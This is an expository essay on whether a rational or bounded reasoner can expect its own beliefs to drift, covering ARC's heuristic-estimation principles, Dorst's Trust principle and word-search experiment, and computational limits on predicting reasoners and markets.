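Arguments can also give partial information. A proof that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879 leaves 5, 6, 7 and 8 as candidates for the sixth digit. The estimate of that digit should then be 6.5, which makes the estimate of the sum 92. When the full calculation shows that the digit is 5, the estimate of the sum drops to 90.5. Given only the proof, an 8 was just as likely and would have raised the estimate to 93.5. The average over the four candidates is 92.

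### Iterated estimation

Christiano and colleagues propose that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, which they call the principle of unpredictable errors. Their first formal version is a condition called iterated estimation. Let Π′ be the arguments considered so far and let Π be a larger set that contains them. Then for every expression Y,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

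The left-hand side is the present estimate of a later estimate of Y, and the right-hand side is the present estimate of Y. After the first digit, for instance, the estimate of the sum is 90.5, so the estimate of what the estimate will be after the second digit must also be 90.5.

This is Goldstein's condition applied to estimates. It must hold exactly at every stage, whereas a logical inductor has to meet its version only in the limit.

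The later arguments are part of the expression G(Y | Π), so the estimator could in principle read them and work out the later estimate. Christiano and colleagues want it to ignore their contents. Combining arguments is hard, and the estimator is supposed to combine only the ones it has been given.

### Error orthogonality

The reasoner who gets carried away by its own arguments satisfies Goldstein's condition. But it is equally likely to end at 0.9, where its credence is 0.2 too high on average, or at 0.1, where its credence is 0.2 too low on average. Its later credence therefore predicts its error, and iterated estimation doesn't reveal this.

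Christiano and colleagues propose a second condition, error orthogonality, which does. Let X be any other expression, or Y itself, and let Π₁ and Π₂ be sets of arguments that are both contained in Π. Then

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

The first bracket is the error in the estimate of Y. The condition requires the product of this error and an estimate of X to have an estimated value of zero. If that value were positive, the error would tend to be larger when the estimate of X was larger, and we could improve the estimate of Y by adding a small multiple of the estimate of X. For the reasoner who gets carried away, we can take X to be Y and use the later credence as the estimate of X. The average product is ½ × (−0.2 × 0.9) + ½ × (0.2 × 0.1) = −0.08, so the condition fails.

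Error orthogonality includes iterated estimation as the special case where X is the constant 1, but only if we also assume that multiplying an expression by the estimator's own estimate of 1 doesn't change its estimate of that expression. This assumption is needed to remove the second factor.

The restrictions on the sets of arguments are essential. In the square-root example, let Y be the sum and X the sixth digit of √101. The only argument is the calculation of that digit. The table shows what happens when this argument is available for some estimates but not others.

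| Used to estimate the sum | Used to estimate the digit | Used to estimate the product | Estimated product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The calculation | The calculation | The calculation | 0 |
| The calculation | The calculation | Nothing | 0 |
| Nothing | Nothing | The calculation | 2.25 |
| Nothing | The calculation | Nothing | 8.25 |

In the second row, the estimator does not yet have the digit, but it can rely on the estimate of the sum taking the digit into account, whatever it is. The third row breaks the rule that Π₂ must be part of Π. Someone who has done the calculation puts the sum at 90.5 and can see that the old estimate of 90 is 0.5 too low, so the product is 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. The fourth row breaks the rule for Π₁. The estimate of the sum stays at 90, but a high digit would mean a high sum, so the digit predicts the error. Christiano and colleagues say only that this product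 is positive, but it equals the variance of one digit, 8.25. Neither case counts against the estimator, because the prediction relies on an argument that the estimator did not use to estimate the sum.

### Passing the test without deserving to

Christiano and colleagues raise two difficulties with both conditions. One is that an estimator could satisfy them trivially. It could check whether the expression it is given is one of its own later estimates of Y and, if so, output its current estimate of Y. Iterated estimation would then hold however bad the estimates were.

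For example, suppose an estimator guesses 9 for every digit it hasn't seen. Its estimate for the sum of twenty digits starts at 180, and each calculation lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Under the special rule, its estimate of its own final estimate is still 180. This satisfies the condition, but the estimate eventually falls to 78, and anyone who knows how digits are usually distributed could have predicted a large fall.

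Christiano and colleagues want the equation to follow from how the estimator handles expressions in general. They don't know whether the cheat would still work if the estimator also had to satisfy linearity and respect for proofs. If those requirements ruled out the cheat, iterated estimation would be much more informative.

The other difficulty is practical. Someone designing an estimator wants conditions that determine its output on simple expressions, such as a product of two numbers. But even the simplest equation that follows from iterated estimation or error orthogonality contains the estimator's own code, so the designer would have to write the estimator before finding out what the equation requires.

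### Zero average error over many problems

To avoid both difficulties, Christiano and colleagues tried judging the estimator by its actual errors instead of by its estimates about itself. They choose a probability distribution over problems and require the average error to be zero. Over many sums of twenty such digits, the estimator that guesses 9 would be about 90 too high on average, so it would fail this requirement even with a special rule about its own estimates.

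The general condition again multiplies the error by a second quantity. If f(Y) is the estimate of Y, and X is a quantity that a program can compute quickly from the problem, then f is X-accurate if

E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0

where E is the average over the chosen distribution. Setting X to 1 gives zero average error. Setting X to f(Y) gives what Christiano and colleagues call self-accuracy, which means that multiplying every estimate by the same constant would not improve them.

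For example, let every problem have the form 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator that always answers 3b has zero average error and is self-accurate. But it isn't a-accurate, because its error is 2a, and the average of 2a × a is 2 rather than 0. It ignores the useful information in a, and adding 2a would make it perfect. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where most of this work took place, points out that accuracy therefore requires an estimator to use the information in X as well as be consistent.

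Linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of predictors, always produces an estimator that is self-accurate and accurate for each predictor. Such an estimator therefore exists whenever the averages exist, and a bounded reasoner only has to compute the weights. Christiano and colleagues tested whether a bounded reasoner could compute them.

### Products of normal variables

In the first test, the estimator receives the covariances of n random variables and has to estimate the average of their product. Each variable has mean zero, and together they follow a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve.

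There is an exact formula. Divide the variables into pairs, multiply the covariances of the pairs, and add up the results over every possible way of pairing them. Four variables have only three pairings, so writing Σ₁₂ for the covariance of the first two, the answer is

Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃

Twenty variables have 654,729,075 pairings, and a hundred have about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸. An argument in this test is a way to add up some of the terms quickly. For example, if we divide twenty variables into five groups of four and pair them only within groups, we get 3⁵ = 243 pairings, but we can compute the total of their terms by multiplying five sums of three terms each.

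When the covariances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, any one partial sum is an accurate estimate on its own, meaning it has zero average error and is self-accurate. But to combine two partial sums correctly, the estimator needs the size of their overlap. Suppose each covers the same number of pairings. If they share none, the estimator should add them, giving each a weight of 1. If they share half, each should get a weight of 2/3, and if they share all of them, 1/2.

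Christiano and colleagues prove that computing this overlap is #P-hard. #P is the class of counting problems where a fast program can check each candidate, such as counting the ways to complete a sudoku grid. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every problem in the class. They start from a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. They then construct one collection with a pairing for every assignment of true and false to the variables, and another with pairings that satisfy every clause of the formula. The pairings that the two collections share correspond exactly to the assignments that make the formula true, so measuring the overlap would count those assignments.

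This result covers only estimators that take a weighted sum of the two arguments. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other fast estimator would be accurate either, but they don't prove it. The estimator can sometimes get an approximate answer easily by drawing random pairings from one collection and counting how many belong to the other. Their version of this method may take exponentially long when the collections are nearly identical, such as two enormous collections that differ by a single pairing. They think another kind of regression would avoid the delay but would probably not be self-accurate.

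The hardness result suggests that we shouldn't require a bounded reasoner's estimates to have zero average error. A reasoner with two sound partial arguments may have no feasible way to improve its estimate, even though someone who knew how the arguments overlap could. Faulting the reasoner for this would bring back much of the idealisation that the view was supposed to avoid.

### Permanents

In the second test, the regression weights are easy to compute, but the resulting estimates can be absurd. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products. Each product multiplies one entry from each row, with no two from the same column, and the sum includes every such choice. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. Computing it for large tables is #P-hard, even if every entry is 0 or 1.

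Christiano and colleagues consider three quick estimates for a table with n rows. The row estimate is n! times the product of the row averages, where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n. The column estimate does the same with the column averages. The third, cruder estimate is n! times the nth power of the whole table's average. Each comes from presuming independence, for example by ignoring that choosing a column in one row rules it out in the others.

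They then fit a regression on tables whose entries are independent draws from a standard bell curve. For tables with three rows, their method gives roughly

0.87 × (row estimate + column estimate) − 0.30 × whole-table estimate

If a table has 9 in one corner and 0.01 everywhere else, its permanent is about 0.002. The row and column estimates are also about 0.002, but the whole-table estimate is about 6.2, so the regression gives about −1.8. A permanent can't be negative when every entry is positive. For a table of nine 1s, all three estimates are exactly right, at 6, but the regression combines them into about 8.7.

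A bad first estimate wouldn't matter much if the estimator could correct it when given a proof that the permanent is positive. Christiano and colleagues know of no natural correction that keeps the accuracy properties. The estimator could perhaps output a fixed positive number for every table without negative entries, but that would discard the three estimates in exactly the cases where they are useful.

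For such tables, it is more natural to multiply the row estimate by the column estimate and divide by the whole-table estimate. The result can't be negative, and for the table of nine 1s it is 6 × 6 / 6 = 6. One can think of this as correcting the whole-table estimate twice, once because the entries must come from different rows and once because they must come from different columns. But Christiano and colleagues don't know of any natural distribution over which this estimator's average error is zero. This reasonable estimator therefore fails the accuracy test, even though one that outputs impossible values passes it.

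The third objection, which they consider perhaps the most serious, is that the choice of distribution is arbitrary. The sum of digits from √101 to √120 is a single number, and nothing about it determines which other problems should count as similar. An estimator could have zero average error over one collection of problems and a large average error over another.

### What is left of the principle

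Christiano and colleagues conclude that iterated estimation and error orthogonality are inadequate in their present form, but that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for them. They still believe that a good heuristic estimator, if one exists, should satisfy some formal version of the principle, but they have no version they find satisfactory. Linearity and respect for proofs are not enough on their own. An algorithm in Neyman's 2024 doctoral thesis for estimating the average output of logic circuits satisfies both, but its estimates can change when it is given an argument that contains no useful information.

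Christiano and colleagues also leave open what an estimator should do when somebody has selected the arguments to mislead it, including whether it should be responsible for noticing the selection. In the square-root example, nine of the twenty digits are 5 or higher, and they add up to 60. A person who showed the estimator only those nine calculations would raise its estimate from 90 to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, although the sum is 78. Each calculation is correct, and the estimator couldn't have predicted the rise from the arguments it had, but the person choosing them could. Christiano and colleagues mention the option of penalising arguments for each computation they contain, which would favour short explanations over long lists of chosen terms.

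ARC is interested in the subject because it hopes to predict how neural networks behave, including on untested inputs, and its later work has concentrated on that. In late September 2026, ARC's website listed seven recent posts, none of them presented as a new formal version of the principle.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a different standard. An estimator of a program's average output should do at least as well as running the program on random inputs for the same amount of time. It should also do so "mechanistically". ARC doesn't define this term formally, but it roughly means working from the program's structure and never assuming that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. ARC says it previously had no particular benchmark for judging when its methods were good enough.

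ARC illustrates "mechanistic" estimation with an example in which an estimate is judged only by the arguments behind it. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a program's average output is 0. The estimator then runs the program on a hundred of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would put the average near 1, but the mechanistic estimator outputs 100/2ⁿ because it has been given no structural reason to expect the same output on other inputs. If the program always outputs 1, running it on another hundred inputs will raise the estimate by another 100/2ⁿ, as the statistician would have predicted. ARC believes that a program that always outputs 1 has some short explanation for doing so, and the estimator could output 1 once given that explanation.

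Taken literally, the same restriction would stop a mathematician from using the fact that seven of their last ten proofs failed. That seems a poor rule for most reasoners. ARC's reason for it is that training may have shaped a neural network to look good on whatever inputs people check.

ARC has had some success with the new standard. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a refined version of a method from the 2022 paper does significantly better than sampling on wide neural networks with random weights. Permanents remain difficult. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, the methods roughly match or beat sampling on several related problems, but are further behind on random tables of 0s and 1s. In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director describes a bold conjecture that, for every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster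 with added computation than the best empirical method does.

ARC still uses the idea behind the square-root example to build these estimates. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that many of ARC's algorithms add up terms that are "subjectively uncorrelated", meaning that learning one doesn't change the best guess about the others. In one example, each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the algorithm estimates the average score. The estimate starts at 0, and each number the algorithm factorises moves it up or down by only 1/2³⁰, just as the first digit of the twenty moved the estimate of the sum from 90 to 90.5.

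## The view that a rational reasoner can expect its belief to drift

On a fifth view, a rational reasoner can expect its credence to rise on average and still welcome the change, because it also expects to become more accurate. The earlier views either forbid such foreseeable drift or excuse it as a limitation. Dorst, who has developed the fifth view over several papers, starts from higher-order uncertainty, or uncertainty about what credence one's own evidence supports.

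### Doubting one's own reading of the evidence

Suppose you look at two spoons and are 0.7 confident that the top one is longer. You may know your credence exactly and still wonder whether the evidence really supports 0.6 or 0.8. Write P for the credences that your evidence supports, whatever they are. You should have higher-order uncertainty if, for some claim p and some number t,

P(p) = t, but P(P(p) = t) < 1

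Dorst argues from disagreement that such doubt is sometimes rational. Your colleague Disa has seen the same spoons, judges lengths as well as you do, and isn't confident that the top one is longer. Most philosophers would say that you should now become less confident. But if you were certain that the evidence supports 0.7, you would have no reason to. Disa can learn about the spoons only through the evidence you share, so you would conclude that she had misread it. Her opinion should move you only if you leave open that you misread it yourself. (A few philosophers accept the other conclusion, that someone who has in fact read the evidence correctly may ignore Disa.)

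Your doubts about the evidence must also affect what you think about the spoons. Otherwise you could rationally think "the top spoon is longer, but my evidence doesn't support being confident of that", and so agree with Disa about the evidence without changing your mind about the spoons. Dorst therefore wants a principle that allows doubt about what the evidence supports but still requires the reasoner to treat the evidence as a guide.

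### Why Reflection is too strong and New Reflection too weak

Applied to evidence, Reflection says that on the supposition that your evidence supports p to degree t, your credence in p should be t. This rules out higher-order uncertainty, even though it sounds like a truism. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue for this in *Deference Done Better*. Suppose a certain set of credences might be the right one, but it includes a credence of only 0.8 that it is the right one. On the supposition that it is right, you should be certain that it is, but Reflection requires you to be 0.8 confident. You can satisfy both demands only by being sure that the right credences contain no such doubt. Dov Samet proved a similar result in 1997.

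In an example from Dorst, three engineers share evidence about whether a plane is safe. Lois has credence 0.5 that it is, Hiedi has 0.9, and Mil has 0.7, partly out of respect for Hiedi's judgement. If Mil learns that 0.7 was the right credence, she also learns that Hiedi was wrong. That removes one of her reasons for optimism, so her credence should fall to 0.6. These numbers are consistent if, for example, Mil gives Lois a 0.2 chance of being right and gives herself and Hiedi 0.4 each, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.7.

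The philosopher Adam Elga proposed a weaker principle, New Reflection. When you suppose that certain credences are the right ones, you should adopt those credences updated on the fact that they are right. This gives Mil the correct answer of 0.6. It also removes the contradiction, because the updated credences assign probability 1 to the original ones being right.

Dorst objects that New Reflection would let you defer to evidence that you know will mislead you. Suppose a clock has one hand, no numbers and twelve possible positions, and that after a glance your evidence supports a credence of 1/3 in the true position and 1/3 in each of its neighbours. If the hand is at 2, you should be 2/3 confident that it is at an odd position, and if it is at 3, you should be 2/3 confident that it is at an even one. You therefore know before you look that the evidence will favour the wrong answer about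 whether the position is odd or even, and that you would do better to keep your credence at 1/2. New Reflection allows this because it compares your credences with the right ones only after both are updated on which credences are right. If the right credences are those for position 2, the hand must be at 2, so both updates give the same result.

### Trust

Dorst's replacement, Trust, uses a minimum instead of an exact value:

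P(p | P(p) ≥ t) ≥ t

Trust is the principle that, supposing the evidence supports p to at least degree t, your credence in p should be at least t. The full principle requires the same after you add any further information. Trust has the same form as the Self-Trust theorem for logical inductors, but uses the credence that the evidence supports instead of the reasoner's own later credence.

The clock case violates Trust. Supposing that the evidence supports "odd" to at least degree 2/3, the hand must be at an even position, so the credence in "odd" should be 0. Mil's case satisfies Trust. If she learns that the right credence is at least 0.7, she rules out only Lois, and her credence rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If she learns that it is at most 0.7, she rules out only Hiedi, and her credence falls to 0.34 / 0.6, or about 0.57. If she learns both, she knows that the right credence is exactly 0.7,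 but her own credence is 0.6. Combining a minimum with a maximum therefore doesn't make Trust equivalent to Reflection.

Dorst defends Trust by connecting it with the value of evidence. You value a set of credences if, for any decision, you expect to do at least as well by deciding with those credences as by deciding with your current ones. The 2016 draft of Dorst's paper presented Trust as equivalent to this condition, but Dorst and colleagues later found, with the help of a computer search, that the equivalence fails in general. They restored the equivalence by extending Trust from claims to all numerical estimates, and named the stronger principle Total Trust. Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the credences' estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends this accuracy result to measures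 that score all of the estimates together.

### Expecting both a rise and an improvement

Total Trust permits drift. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) gives a minimal example with two possibilities, good and bad, to which the reasoner gives 0.5 each. In the good case it will become certain that it is in the good case, and in the bad case it will stay at 0.5. Its expected later credence in "good" is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, higher than its current 0.5. Yet the change can't make its credence less accurate, since the reasoner ends up either closer to the truth or where it started.

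An ordinary Bayesian will object that the reasoner in the bad case has learned something. It hasn't become certain of "good", and it knows that it would have in the good case, so it should conclude that it is in the bad case. Its credence in "good" would then fall to 0, and the average would be 0.5 again. Dorst replies that this assumes a reasoner can always tell what it has and hasn't learned. People often seem able to tell which case they are in when they are in one case but not when they are in the other. For example, a drunk person may not be able to tell that they are drunk, even though a sober person can usually tell that they are sober.

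Two theorems connect drift with higher-order uncertainty. If a reasoner's later credences will contain no such uncertainty, the reasoner values them exactly when it expects no drift. But if they may contain it, and a reasoner with at least one set of starting credences would value them, then there are infinitely many sets of starting credences with which a reasoner would value them and still expect its credence in some claim to drift.

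### Words with missing letters

In Dorst's main example, Haley sees a string such as P?A?ET, where each question mark stands for a missing letter, and has seven seconds to think and decide whether an English word fits. (PLANET does.) A fair coin has determined whether a word fits, so her credence starts at 1/2. If a word fits, she finds it half the time.

If she finds a word, she knows the string has a solution. Otherwise, she may be unsure what to think, because she might be missing something obvious. Dorst supposes that strings with a solution contain subtle hints, which should affect her credence even though she can't be sure whether they are there. The table compares the credences Dorst considers rational with those of a reasoner that takes into account only whether it found a word.

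| Case | Chance | Credence in Dorst's model | Credence from "found" or "not found" alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No word exists | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A word exists and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| A word exists and she misses it | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 7/12 | 1/2 |

Haley can therefore expect the rational credence to rise from 1/2 to 7/12. Dorst points out that his model is never less accurate than the other model and is more accurate when she misses a word, so its expected squared error is 1/12 rather than 1/6.

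*Rational Polarization* anticipates the reply that Haley should just respond to what she observed. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, an essay on LessWrong, develops that reply. If Haley notices a feeling that the string looks like a word, the feeling is an observation, and she can have credences about how often it occurs when there is a word and when there isn't. If she isn't sure what she noticed, her credences should reflect that too. The essay concludes that once she has credences about everything she might observe, she can no longer expect her belief to drift.

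For example, suppose she gets the feeling for 80% of the words she misses and for 20% of the strings with no word. If she finds nothing but has the feeling, her credence should be 2/3, as in Dorst's model. If she finds nothing and doesn't have the feeling, it should be 1/9. Her average credence over all cases is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.45 × 1/9 = 0.5. An ordinary Bayesian can respond to hints, but must treat their absence as evidence against a word.

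Dorst answers that this reply assumes anyone who can distinguish two situations at all can do so with certainty. In his model, Haley's credence is higher when hints are present, but she can't identify any feeling or other sign of this. He compares her to a humble person who doesn't know that they are humble. This seems possible, since many mental processes affect people's judgement without their noticing.

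But responding to a difference one can't identify doesn't by itself produce a drift. If we change one number in Dorst's model, so that the rational credence is 1/6 when no word exists, Haley still can't tell whether hints are present. She still has higher-order uncertainty, because she doesn't know whether 1/6 or 2/3 is right. The average is now 1/2 × 1/6 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. This version is also more accurate than Dorst's by the comparison he uses against the ordinary Bayesian.

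The drift depends on an assumption, included in Dorst's general theorem about word searches, that the absence of hints never lowers the credence further than an unsuccessful search alone would. For the similar task of searching an argument for flaws, he explains that if there is no flaw, you learn only that you didn't find one. The assumption is reasonable for someone who picks up hints but never notices their absence. Whether people are like this is partly an empirical question.

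### What people did with the missing letters

Dorst recruited 250 English speakers online and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant judged four fair coin tosses. Some participants saw word searches, and a comparison group saw marbles drawn from an urn. Within each group, some could get conclusive evidence only of heads and the others only of tails. A word search contained a word only if the coin had landed on the side that could be confirmed. An urn contained one black marble and one of another colour if the coin had landed on that side, and no black marble otherwise. A black marble therefore showed how the coin had landed, and any other colour was weak evidence whose strength participants could work out exactly.

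Everyone started close to 50%. Their average credences in heads after seeing the evidence were as follows.

| Evidence | Could get conclusive evidence of heads | Could get conclusive evidence of tails | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word searches | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points |
| Marbles | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points |

The word searches moved the two groups' beliefs apart significantly more than the marbles did. One of Dorst's six main predictions failed, because the 57.7% was not significantly higher than the 54.6%.

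Most of the drift came from participants who didn't lower their credence enough. In the heads group, the average rose to 67.4% for strings with a solution, so it should have fallen to about 32.6% for the others to keep the overall average at 50%. It fell only to 47.7%. Participants may have been rationally unsure what to make of an unsuccessful search, as Dorst proposes, or they may have made the ordinary mistake of ignoring the evidence it provided. The marbles only partly control for a general tendency to underreact to weak evidence, because participants knew exactly how often a black marble would turn up but had to estimate how often they find a word that exists.

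Dorst also tested the distinctive part of the model, that people respond to words they miss. Among participants who said they hadn't found a word, the average credence that one existed was 42.0% when one did and 39.0% when none did. In the model, these figures are 67% and 33%. The observed difference was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

Many participants who said they had found a word weren't confident that one existed, so Dorst suspected these reports were unreliable. He repeated the comparison with everyone who was less than 100% confident, and got a significant difference, 52.3% against 44.6%. He hadn't planned this analysis. It also treats people who found the word but reported, say, 95% confidence as if they had missed it, which could produce such a difference even if participants weren't sensitive to hints. The experiment is good evidence that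 an outsider can predict how word searches will move people's beliefs, but weak evidence that the movement is rational.

### Trading on the drift

A reader's comment on the LessWrong essay proposes a Dutch book that works only if the reasoner sells a ticket for less than it has to. The reasoner has credence 0.50 in heads and expects to have credence 0.52 after the search. The bookmaker buys a ticket on heads from it for 0.50 and a ticket on tails for 0.48, with the tails ticket to be handed over after the search. The two tickets together cost 0.98 and pay 1. The reasoner can refuse 0.48 and ask 0.50 for the tails ticket today, because that ticket pays the same whenever it changes hands.

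The bookmaker from the argument for Goldstein's condition has a better plan. He buys a ticket on "a word exists" from Haley for 1/2 and sells her, for 7/12, a ticket that pays whatever credence her evidence will support after the search. He hopes to sell the first ticket back at that credence and keep 1/12. But in Dorst's model, a rational credence of 1/3 occurs only when no word exists, so if he asks for 1/3, Haley can infer that the ticket is worthless and refuses to buy it. He is left with that ticket and must still pay her 1/3 on the one he sold. Dorst proves that no Dutch book works against a reasoner that values its later credences, as long as the available bets don't depend on what those credences turn out to be.

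This protects the credences that Haley's evidence supports, but not necessarily the ones she has. Suppose she always knows her actual credence, will trade at it, and expects it to average 7/12. The bookmaker can then use her actual credence in both trades and gain 1/12 every time. She can prevent this by treating her own credence as evidence. If she usually responds well to hints, a credence of 2/3 suggests that a word exists, and 1/3 suggests that none does.

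Lasonen-Aarnio's *Is evidence about one's own doxastic states inert?* argues that one's own opinion can be evidence in much the same way as a friend's. An example from David Christensen shows why this may sound absurd. You do a sum in your head and get 43. Learning that a reliable friend also got 43 should make you more confident, but reflecting that you got 43 yourself should apparently change nothing. Lasonen-Aarnio responds that if people don't have perfect access to their own opinions, they can learn what they think, much as they can learn what a friend thinks. And if a friend's opinion can be evidence about what the shared evidence supports, so can one's own.

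In one of Lasonen-Aarnio's examples, you are 0.9 confident of the claim "I have credence 0.8 in something", because you aren't sure what your credences are. If you suppose that your credence in this claim is 0.8, you should be certain of the claim, because the supposition makes it true. So learning your own credence can change what you should believe. The example also violates Reflection for present credences, which would require a credence of 0.8 on that supposition.

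If Haley uses her own credence in this way and knows how reliable it is, she is an ordinary Bayesian with one more observation, and she should not expect her belief to drift. Dorst could answer that she may be rationally unsure what her credence shows, just as she was unsure about the string. So the drift can continue only if she can't tell what her credence is or doesn't know how much weight to give it.

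### A long series of searches

A rise from 1/2 to 7/12 is small, but Dorst wants to explain how people can foresee large changes in their political beliefs. Suppose Haley does a thousand searches, each with its own coin. If her average credence rises to about 7/12 and she treats the coins as independent, she will go from about 50% confident to almost certain that more than half landed heads.

A reasoner that values its later credences can't expect this. If it is 90% sure that it will end up at least 90% confident of a claim, its credence now must be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Valuing is also transitive, so if Haley values each step, she must value the whole series. Dorst weakens the requirement so that each step must be valuable only for the question Haley cares about, namely how the searches went and how the coins landed. This allows her to forget the letters after each search, because forgetting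 them doesn't change her credences on that question. Dorst proves that she can then approve of every step while predicting, with as much confidence as you like, that the series will make her almost certain of the claim. At the start, she would choose to do the first search but not the whole series.

The proof relies on an odd kind of forgetting, in which Haley forgets the letters but becomes certain which credence was rational. If that credence was 2/3, her original beliefs imply that a word existed. To keep her credence in a word at 2/3, the proof assigns her a credence of 1/3 in a possibility she had originally ruled out, that 2/3 was the rational credence even though no word existed. Dorst calls the method "rather baroque" and conjectures that more intuitive ones exist.

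### Rational by which standard

In *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality*, Schwarz doubts that an ideal reasoner could have higher-order uncertainty about what a known body of evidence supports. The degree of support is as fixed as the product 23 × 17, so an ideal reasoner that knows its evidence also knows what that evidence supports. Schwarz is inclined to add that ideal reasoners always know what their evidence is.

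Unlike Dorst, Schwarz concludes that people shouldn't always believe what their evidence supports. If some statistics support a surprising claim but people have no time for the analysis that would show this support, they shouldn't become confident of the claim, just as they shouldn't insist on Goldbach's conjecture. Schwarz extends this to an ideal reasoner that has good reason to think it isn't ideal, and says that working out how such doubts should affect belief would require a good model of non-ideal rationality.

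In the word-completion task, whether Haley can rationally expect her belief to drift depends on the standard of rationality. Suppose she fails to complete ?E?RT and lowers her credence to 1/3, and someone then whispers "heart". Dorst says that a credence above 1/3 was already rational for her, because she knew that HEART is a word and failed to make proper use of that knowledge. But full use of it would have made her certain. A reasoner that made full use of its vocabulary would end at 1 when a word exists and at 0 when none does, so its average credence would be 1/2. A reasoner that considered only whether it had found a word would also average 1/2. Dorst's figure of 2/3 reflects a standard between these two, which requires Haley to make some, but not full, use of a word she hasn't thought of. His model assumes this standard without deriving it from her limits, such as having only seven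 seconds.

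## Who is predicting, what they know and how much they can compute

An observer with a dictionary can predict the results of Haley's word searches better than she can. In Dorst's model, if a word fits the string, the observer expects her credence to rise from 1/2 to 5/6 on average, since it ends at 1 if she finds the word and at 2/3 if she misses it. If no word fits, the observer expects it to fall to 1/3. Haley, who doesn't know whether a word fits, expects it to rise to 7/12 on average. The three predictions differ only because of what the predictor knows.

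Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work, defines efficiency relative to a predictor. An agent's estimates are efficient "relative to you" if you can't predict which way they will err. Arbital compares this with share prices, which can be badly wrong even though hardly anyone can predict in which direction.

### The simulation argument

Suppose a deterministic program has credence 0.5 in a claim and will have credence 0.8 after an hour's work. A machine ten times as fast, running the same program on the same inputs, reaches 0.8 in six minutes and can then predict the rise of 0.3 with certainty. This prediction doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true. A fast enough machine can predict any deterministic reasoner's changes of mind in the same way, so a rule that credences must be unpredictable to every computable predictor would forbid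 such a reasoner from changing its mind by thinking. The rule therefore has to specify how much the predictor can compute.

A reasoner has no general way to predict its conclusions before it reaches them. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) adapts a standard proof from computer science to show this. Suppose a general method could predict, within T steps, the yes-or-no answer that any program reaches within T steps. Someone could then write a program that uses the method to predict its own answer and gives the opposite one, so the method would be wrong about that program. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the program it predicts. Lloyd concludes that people can't in general know what they will decide until they have thought it through, though a fast enough simulation of their brain could predict the decision before they make it.

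The proof covers only methods that give the exact answer for every program. A mathematician who can't say what credence they will have tonight may still know that their confidence in new proofs usually falls on rereading. Drift is an average, and averages are often easy to estimate even when we can't predict the individual results.

Economists face the same problem with the efficient market hypothesis, which says that prices already reflect all available information and so form a martingale. In *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009) argue that any claim that a market is efficient should specify the resources of its traders. They prove that a market can be efficient for traders with a given amount of memory but not for traders with one unit more. In the simplest case, a price moves up or down by 1 each day. In each block of three days, the first two moves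 are coin tosses, and the third is up if those two agreed and down if they didn't. A trader who remembers only yesterday's move can't predict today's, but one who remembers the last two days can predict every third move.

Removing the patterns that a weak predictor can detect may even help a stronger one. In another of their examples, a trader with a short memory changes prices by trading, and a trader with a longer memory can then earn more than it could have before. This is a toy model, but it shows that a reasoner can correct every drift it can detect and still become more predictable to someone else.

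According to *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026), traders in practice can't extract useful information from past prices because doing so takes too much computation. The paper proves that deciding whether a market will reach a given state is, in general, PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists conjecture that the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

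### Three predictions about one sum

A student multiplies 23 by 17, gets 381, and is 90% confident of the answer. The student is about to recheck it and expects to end up certain that it is right or certain that it is wrong. By the student's own estimate, the credence in 381 will rise to 1 with probability 0.9 and fall to 0 with probability 0.1, so the expected change is zero.

A friend checks the student's answer by casting out nines, which means adding the digits of each number until one digit remains. This turns 23 into 5 and 17 into 8. The product of 5 and 8 is 40, which reduces to 4, so the right answer must also reduce to 4. The student's answer, 381, becomes 12 and then 3. The friend now knows that the answer is wrong and expects the student's credence in it to fall from 0.9 to 0.

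A teacher has marked a thousand of the student's earlier answers, all given with 90% confidence, and found 200 of them wrong. Without looking at the student's current sum, the teacher expects further thinking to lower the student's confidence by 0.1 on average.

The student's own expectation is the easiest standard to meet, and a student who has never considered what the recheck might show meets it automatically. The friend's method represents the standard of "any efficient strategy", which is far too strict for a single sum. For any single claim, some very fast program gives the right answer, because one program prints "true" and another prints "false". Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a strategy to keep winning over an endless series. A program that always prints "true" can do that only if the prices are too low. A fairer test for a single case is whether the student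 had any reason to try this quick check.

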